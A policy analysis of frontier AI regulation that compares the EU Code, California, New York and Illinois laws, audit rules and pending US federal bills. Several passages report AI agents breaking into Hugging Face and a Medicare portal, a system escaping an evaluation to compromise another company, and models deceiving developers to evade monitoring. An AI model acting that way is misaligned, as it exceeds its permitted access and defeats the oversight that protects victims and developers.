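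Safety advocates object that companies choose their own limits. Defenders of the Code usually reply that nobody yet knows the right numbers, and that a written limit with reasons is better than an unwritten one. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Code turns broad duties into concrete standards that will probably make companies safer. The Code's procedure is indeed much more specific than Article 55, but two companies can follow it and accept very different levels of risk.

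The Code's lead authors also worried about its scope. They wrote the safety chapter for about five to 15 developers, but expected hundreds of models to pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. A small AI Office would then have to spread its attention over many models that were no longer near the frontier. The Commission can raise the threshold, and developers can try to show that a particular model doesn't pose a systemic risk.

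Outsiders can't easily judge whether the margins are adequate, because companies give the full Model Reports only to the AI Office and need only publish summaries. The Office can compare margins across companies. If one company allows 5 points for weak testing and another allows 20 for a similar test, the Office can ask both to explain the difference and could eventually use their answers to propose a common minimum.

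## State laws in the United States on testing, disclosure and audits

Congress has not passed a general safety law for frontier models, so most American legislation on them comes from the states. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which would have required developers to test their most expensive models and hold back dangerous ones, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and Illinois will also require a yearly audit.

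### SB 1047 and reasonable care

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to keep such a model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence cases, where a court asks what a prudent person would have done in the defendant's position. A court can compare a structural engineer's design with a building code, but for AI it would have had to rely on expert witnesses and industry practice.

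The bill required developers to secure a model against theft before training began, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. According to an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would also have had to hire independent auditors, and a new state board would have set the auditing standards.

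The ban on release was a performance rule that set no numerical limit. If testers had got useful help with a nerve agent in two of 1,000 attempts, the developer would have had to record this result and decide whether the remaining risk was reasonable. It wouldn't have needed prior approval to release the model, but the state's attorney general could have gone to court to stop the release. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat offence. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

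### The veto

Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

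Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that it only called for the largest developers to do safety testing they had already promised. He rejected the charge that it was not based on evidence, saying that leading AI researchers had helped shape it.

The objection about size has gained some support since then, because Kaplan's figures imply that some leading models of 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, so that objection can't be the main reason Newsom accepted one bill and rejected the other. The objection about high-risk settings is reasonable for uses like hiring software but weaker for weapons, since a model that explains how to make a nerve agent is dangerous whichever company runs it.

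### What SB 53 requires instead

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on regulating frontier models. Wiener based SB 53 partly on their recommendations, and the law has been in force since January 2026. It addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

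A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the security of model weights. The law doesn't set any thresholds or prescribe any tests. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that a developer only has to say whether and how it deals with catastrophic risks.

The promises a developer makes in its framework are legally binding. Suppose a company writes that outside experts will spend 200 hours trying to get help with weapons from each new model before its release. If it releases a model after only 50 hours of this testing, it breaks the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework had promised 50 hours, the same release would have been legal. The company can lower its promise for the next model, as long as it publishes the new framework and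 its reasons within 30 days.

| Subject | What the law requires of a large developer | What the developer decides in its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Describe how it sets and assesses thresholds; publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time of release | Which tests to run and what result is too dangerous |
| Safeguards | Describe how it applies them and reviews whether they are adequate | How strong they must be |
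| Outside testers | Describe its approach and disclose how far they took part | Whether to use any, and for how long |
| Use inside the company | Send the state summaries of any risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | What those assessments cover |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Nothing that changes these deadlines |

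A developer that did no adversarial testing would violate Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, but would violate SB 53 only if it had promised such testing in its framework.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement to satisfy opponents, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Without audits, the state depends heavily on employees to find out whether a company has skipped a test it promised. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. The final version does not protect contractors, although a contractor on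 a red team might be the first to notice that the company had cut its testing short.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A company can black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

### New York and Illinois

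New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The details of the New York law below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the Illinois dates come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

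| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| Safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
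| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company large enough to fall under the law's main duties, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, whereas the European Union can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A $1 million fine would probably matter less to a frontier developer than the bad publicity.

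These laws have become more alike in their use of frameworks, reports and deadlines. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research centre CSIS, finds that the states still disagree on key definitions and on which companies and models to cover. The Illinois audit is the most important difference because someone outside the company will have to examine the evidence every year, even if no employee complains.

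### The first year of disclosure

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 on similar grounds. Regulating too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check what they say.

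By this measure, the incident reports have been disappointing so far. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara. People learned about this and similar incidents from the AI companies, the victims, independent researchers and government evaluators.

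The gap comes from the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. Legislators narrowed some categories to cases with actual harm shortly before the bill passed. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. A break-in that injures nobody can therefore go unreported, even if it reveals a weakness that could later lead to disaster. GovAI recommends that states require reports of near misses, including those during training and testing, and independent investigations of the serious ones.

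The public can't yet tell how many reports California has received, because the reports are confidential and the state's emergency office doesn't have to give the legislature its first anonymised summary until January 2027. The published frameworks are easier to judge, since anyone can compare a company's promises with its system cards. But outsiders usually can't tell how well a company ran the tests it reports.

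Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) is harsher and argues that the law is not enough, citing nuclear power, where regulation also relies on inspections and verification.

In December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also require reports of incidents like the Hugging Face attack and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom's administration has recommended baseline safety standards and a "kill switch" for models, both of which were in SB 1047. Newsom maintains that he was right to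 veto SB 1047 at the time. A draft federal bill would override state laws on model development for three years, which could block many of these measures.

### The audit laws of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Companies, non-profits and universities can apply, and must explain their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing these organizations and the procedures for suspending them.

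AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to CalMatters. Designation under SB 813, by contrast, is an optional mark of expertise. The AB 1405 registry will also let people report misconduct by registered auditors.

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) defines a covered AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework would probably qualify. Red-teaming that only measures how often a model helps with explosives probably would not, because it tests the model rather than the company's controls, so the red team could presumably keep working without registration.

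Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires anyone to have a model audited. SB 813 states that a company doesn't need an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California, and AB 1405 regulates the auditors. A duty to hire an auditor has to come from another law. One such law is SB 1119, signed a day later, which requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). California still has no equivalent of the Illinois audit for frontier models.

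According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have let private bodies certify AI models as safe. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators later dropped this protection and proposed a state commission on AI standards. The bill at that stage also counted an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" as an audit, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In late August 2026 legislators removed the commission and the provisions for writing such standards but kept the plan for auditors. The law still requires the agency to convene working groups to help identify standards, and these groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

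### The software industry's objection

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, still opposed SB 813 after the August amendments. In a letter to the bill's author, it called the plan premature because California had not decided which uses of AI need an outside audit or what the auditors should examine. It also objected that the bill does not require applicants to have minimum experience, accreditation or independently validated methods. The alliance prefers international standards, along with risk management programmes and impact assessments that companies carry out themselves.

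The alliance also argued that companies might feel pressured to get the voluntary audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes it relevant, though not conclusive, that an audit followed a standard identified under the law. A company without an audit could have a harder time persuading a court that it had been careful, so companies might buy audits mainly as protection against lawsuits. The alliance wanted the law to state that going without an audit can't by itself prove negligence. The final text says only that failing to meet a standard doesn't create liability on its own.

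This concern is plausible, and supporters of audits might welcome the pressure. The complaint about timing is less convincing because the agency has more than a year to write its criteria and must align them with existing professional standards where practicable. The early state boiler codes did conflict, as the alliance would expect, but engineers wrote a common code partly because of those conflicts.

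OpenAI is a member of the alliance but supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI also urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. Anthropic had supported SB 53 the year before. This support is only weak evidence that developers would accept binding limits on their models, since SB 813 and AB 1405 don't require them to buy an audit and SB 53 lets them choose their own thresholds.

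### What an auditor can check

An AI auditor mostly has to work with the developer's own framework, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting standards that the company didn't write. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes standards for how companies should work with outside assessors as still at an early stage. Developers can strongly influence when such an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published.

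An auditor can still check whether a company followed its own framework. Suppose the company commits to having testers make 500 attempts to get a model's help with a chemical weapon, and to not releasing the model if more than five succeed. The auditor can check from the records that the testers made all 500 attempts and counted the successes correctly, and that the company released the same version it tested. These are ordinary auditing tasks, and they would expose a company that skipped the test or changed the result.

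The auditor could also repeat the test. If four of 500 new attempts succeed, the model passes again, but the true success rate could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 2 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, the auditor would need about 300 attempts with no successes, or about 900 with only four. A good auditor could therefore report that the company had kept its promise, but that its test was too small to show that the true rate was below 1 percent.

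The California laws don't give auditors a standard for judging whether a company's limit is low enough, so a company that allows 1 percent and a competitor that allows 5 percent could both get a clean audit. An ASME boiler inspector, by contrast, can reject a boiler that meets its maker's own specification but not the ASME code.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The first is the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. At the second, auditors see more confidential material, depend less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole, including its security and its internal use of models. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.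 At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but no auditor could currently provide that assurance if a law required it.

Even a careful audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly adjust models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which it remains valid. They also want automated monitoring between full reviews and a new review after a major release or serious incident. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois suits slow-changing matters, such as who can stop a release, better than the behaviour of a model that the developer updates every few weeks.

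It is harder to keep an auditor independent when the developer pays. SB 813 allows an auditor to charge market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. This removes the most obvious incentive to favor the developer, but the developer could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to prevent this, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that inspects the auditors. The United States created such a body for financial auditors in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Pressure on the people who do the checking can persist even under close federal supervision, as it did for Boeing employees who approved work on the FAA's behalf.

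Illinois will require its first audits in 2028, a year before registration becomes compulsory in California. Unless a standards body or regulator publishes common limits by then, auditors will be able to check whether each developer kept its promises but will have little basis for judging any developer's limits too lax.

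## Federal power in the United States to test and block AI models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its powers over exports to force an AI company to take two models off the market, although Congress had never passed a law for that purpose. Bills now before Congress would give the government explicit power to block models, and they differ most on who has to prove what before a release.

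### The June order and the export controls

Until April 2026, the Trump administration dismissed the national security risks of AI and mostly tried to override state safety laws, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). The administration's attitude changed that month, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. In June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement.

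On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. A company may refuse to give the government early access to a model, but refusing is a serious commercial risk because the government can force a withdrawal by other means.

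Export law is an awkward tool for controlling AI models. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. But a foreign chatbot customer receives only the chatbot's answers, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers, so it is debatable whether the company has exported anything.

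The arrangement also lacks most of what makes other prior approvals predictable. An aircraft manufacturer can read the strength rules before it designs a wing, and a carmaker can crush a roof in its own laboratory by the same procedure NHTSA will use. AI developers have no published criteria to test against. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials treat competitors equally, or whether a released model passed a test or merely drew no objection.

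### The summer's incidents and the September accord

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents in the summer of 2026 put pressure on the federal government to act. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June, as Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports. In one case an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September.

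A government check just before public release would not have prevented all of these incidents. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes a system that escaped during an internal evaluation and compromised another company's working systems. Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, responded with a bill to monitor how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models to a bill already before the House.

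The White House chose an agreement instead. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with four commitments but no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

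The auditors will therefore be in place up to a month before the standards they might check, which each company will write for itself. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges may still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices. But that law would not punish a company for weak safety controls unless it had misled the public about them.

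### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft was 269 pages long, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Seven weeks later, its provisions on frontier models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July version would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit, much as Illinois does. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to retain an independent verification organisation. This private body would hold a federal licence and could see the developer's unredacted records at any time.

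The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. NHTSA similarly weighed benefits against costs for roof strength, but with much better data. Two competent verifiers could disagree widely about the chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic, and the summary includes no method for resolving such a disagreement.

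If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, even if the model had never left the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

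The July bill would have made this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would therefore have given the government a new power but also limited its existing ones. The Commerce Department could no longer have used export controls for that reason, though it might have justified them on other grounds, such as espionage.

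The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave employees no route for reporting violations. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticises how little the bill did to set up the office that would run the system.

### Three bills and Anthropic's draft

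By early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer, and find that all three have the same basic structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released its draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government safety standards. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, including a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

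The draft also comes closer than any other federal bill to limiting capability. The government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could make companies state and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. CAISI would need a measure of capability to enforce such a bound, and Kaplan's objections to pretraining loss show how hard it would be to choose one.

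Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. He had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). His bill would require approval before an advanced model is released, and independent verification organisations would do the assessments. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise the administration's current approach. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

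Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. Under this draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The comparison with today is fair, because the Commerce Department did not need a judge's permission when it made Anthropic withdraw its models in June. That episode also gives AI companies an understandable reason to want a judge involved, and Anthropic's reason is partly commercial.

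| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can block a release, and on what proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government | Government evaluators inside the company | The Secretary of Commerce, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, through its conditions for approval | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval |
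| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organisations | The government; in the July version, the Secretary of Commerce on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | The statute's threshold, as a court interprets it | Evaluators without a federal licence | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk |

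The proposals would also take effect at different speeds. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. The July FRONTIER Act gave the regulator 180 days to write its main rules, including those for licensing verifiers. A system of prior approval like MONITOR's can't work properly until verifiers exist and companies know what to submit. A court could in principle hear a case under Anthropic's draft without waiting for such rules.

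None of the bills is close to becoming law. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### A doubtful test result under each proposal

Suppose testers make 400 attempts to get a new model's help with a biological weapon, and two succeed. The measured rate is 0.5 percent, but with so few successes the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.06 to 1.8 percent. Suppose also that most experts would accept a rate below 1 percent. A model with a true rate of exactly 1 percent would still show two or fewer successes in about 24 percent of such tests.

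Under the SAFE AI Act, the result would depend on how the government worded its standard. If the standard capped the measured rate at 1 percent, the model would pass. If the developer had to show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was below 1 percent, the model would fail for now, because showing this takes about 630 attempts with only two successes. The evaluators could run another 230 attempts, and the model would pass if none succeeded. Even then, the Secretary could block it as unacceptably dangerous.

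The MONITOR Act would have a similar effect through a different process. A verifier would report the two successes, and the regulator could ask for a longer test before deciding. The model would stay off the market in the meantime, even if it later turned out to be safe.

The FRONTIER Act would set no federal limit that the model could exceed. The verifier might consider the safeguards inadequate and press the developer to improve them. To block the release under the July version, however, the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk and defend that finding at a hearing. Two successes in 400 attempts would hardly be enough. The Secretary would also need evidence of what a person could do with the answers, and the laboratory trial with novices was too small to provide it, so the developer could probably release the model.

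The developer would be in at least as strong a position under Anthropic's draft, because the government would have to persuade a judge before it could block a model. If an attacker later found a technique that worked in a third of attempts, the government would have a stronger case, but people would already be using the model.

The four proposals could therefore lead to opposite results on the same evidence, even if everyone agreed on the tolerable rate. Prior approval places the consequences of uncertainty on the developer, as it does for aircraft. An emergency power with a high burden of proof leaves them with the public, much as recall law does for cars until NHTSA can establish a defect.

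### Authority from Congress and review by courts

A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that an emergency statute allowing the president to regulate imports did not authorise tariffs. A company could cite both cases against a general licensing system based on export law. The government would answer that Congress passed the export statute to keep dangerous technology from foreign adversaries, and that judges often defer to the executive on national security. This argument is reasonable for rules on foreign access to a model but much weaker for rules on releasing a model to Americans.

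A company would have trouble getting a court to review the reasons for an export decision. *State Farm* requires agencies to explain their choices, but that duty comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export statute from that Act. The company could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and few such lawsuits finish that quickly.

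A statute written for AI would solve most of the authority problem. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes without deferring to the agency's reading, but it accepted that Congress may leave choices to an agency with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Congress could therefore let CAISI set a maximum failure rate. Congress could also decide how repeatable the test must be, since the requirement of identical results in *Chrysler* came from the wording of the car safety act.

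The statute's wording would also determine how much evidence the agency needed. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on workers' exposure to benzene because the agency had not shown that the existing level posed a significant risk. The lead opinion suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. An AI regulator under a similar statute would need some estimate of harm, which the rate of successful attacks on a model does not measure.

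Courts give agencies latitude when the science is unsettled. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's optimistic assumption about leaks from buried nuclear waste and said that courts should be most deferential to agencies' predictions at the frontiers of science. An agency that admitted the weaknesses of its AI tests and explained why it had chosen a cautious limit would have a fair chance of seeing the limit upheld under this precedent.

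Congress must also avoid handing government power to a private company. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private body to help run a telephone subsidy because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final decision. The July FRONTIER Act seems to respect this limit, since a verifier could only refer a model to the Secretary. The law would be easier to challenge in court if a verifier's refusal automatically blocked a release.

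### Free speech

The First Amendment could limit a licensing law even if Congress's authority were clear. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the software's source code was speech and that the licensing rule was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court agreed that code can be speech but limited the protection, upholding an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order was aimed at what the program did.

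Companies would find it harder to claim First Amendment protection for model weights than for source code, because programmers can read source code and learn from it, while nobody reads billions of weights. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein uses this difference to argue against a general right to publish weights. Some releases might still deserve protection, for example when researchers share a small model to demonstrate a result.

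Scholars disagree more sharply about whether the Constitution protects a model's answers. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it protects most of them, partly because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib replies in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that no person intends to communicate any particular answer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

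If the courts treated a release as speech, the procedure for blocking it would matter. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. On that standard, Anthropic's draft would be the easiest to defend and the MONITOR Act the hardest. The government would argue that it was licensing a dangerous machine, as in *Corley*. That argument is strong for a model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but weaker for one that only explains something a textbook could also explain.

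Duties to publish safety reports raise a separate problem because the Constitution restricts compelled speech. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) lets the government require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied this principle narrowly in two cases. It ruled against a law that made social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech and similar content (*X Corp. v. Bonta*), and against a requirement that websites report how their content might harm children (*NetChoice v. Bonta*).

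A company would therefore have little ground to object to a rule requiring it to disclose how many of 400 attacks succeeded. It could more plausibly object to having to publish its opinion on whether a model's dangers are acceptable. Confidential reports to a regulator may be easier to defend than public ones, though confidentiality alone was not enough in *NetChoice*, where the reports went to the state and not to the public.

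### Federal override of state law

Congress can override state laws, but a president can't do so by order alone. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the override was so broad that it made the draft harmful on balance.

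The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override of state law. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The summary from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the statutes the override targeted. States would have kept their general laws, their protections for children and their rules on how people use AI.

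The December versions have moved further. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors call it a "floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. After criticism, the company called the wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026).

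Under car safety law, a state may not set its own standard for something that a federal standard already covers, but injured people can often still sue. The Supreme Court limited that right in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), barring a lawsuit over a car without an airbag because the federal rule had deliberately let manufacturers choose among passive restraints. The case for a single national rule is stronger for precise tests that every product must pass than for rules on reports and frameworks. Conflicting tests can force a company to build different products, whereas a developer can usually satisfy reporting and framework rules by writing one document that meets the strictest state's requirements.

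### What companies and advocates want

In September, advocacy groups as different as Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders (ARI, 2026). They want the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards. They also want independent evaluations to be mandatory before companies use models internally or externally, and strong state laws to be preserved. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting these demands. The revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the central one because it has no binding federal standards.

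OpenAI calls for mandatory national requirements and common limits on capability without specifying who would set the limits or who could stop a release, so its position is compatible with several of the bills. Anthropic's draft defines the government's power more specifically and restricts it more.

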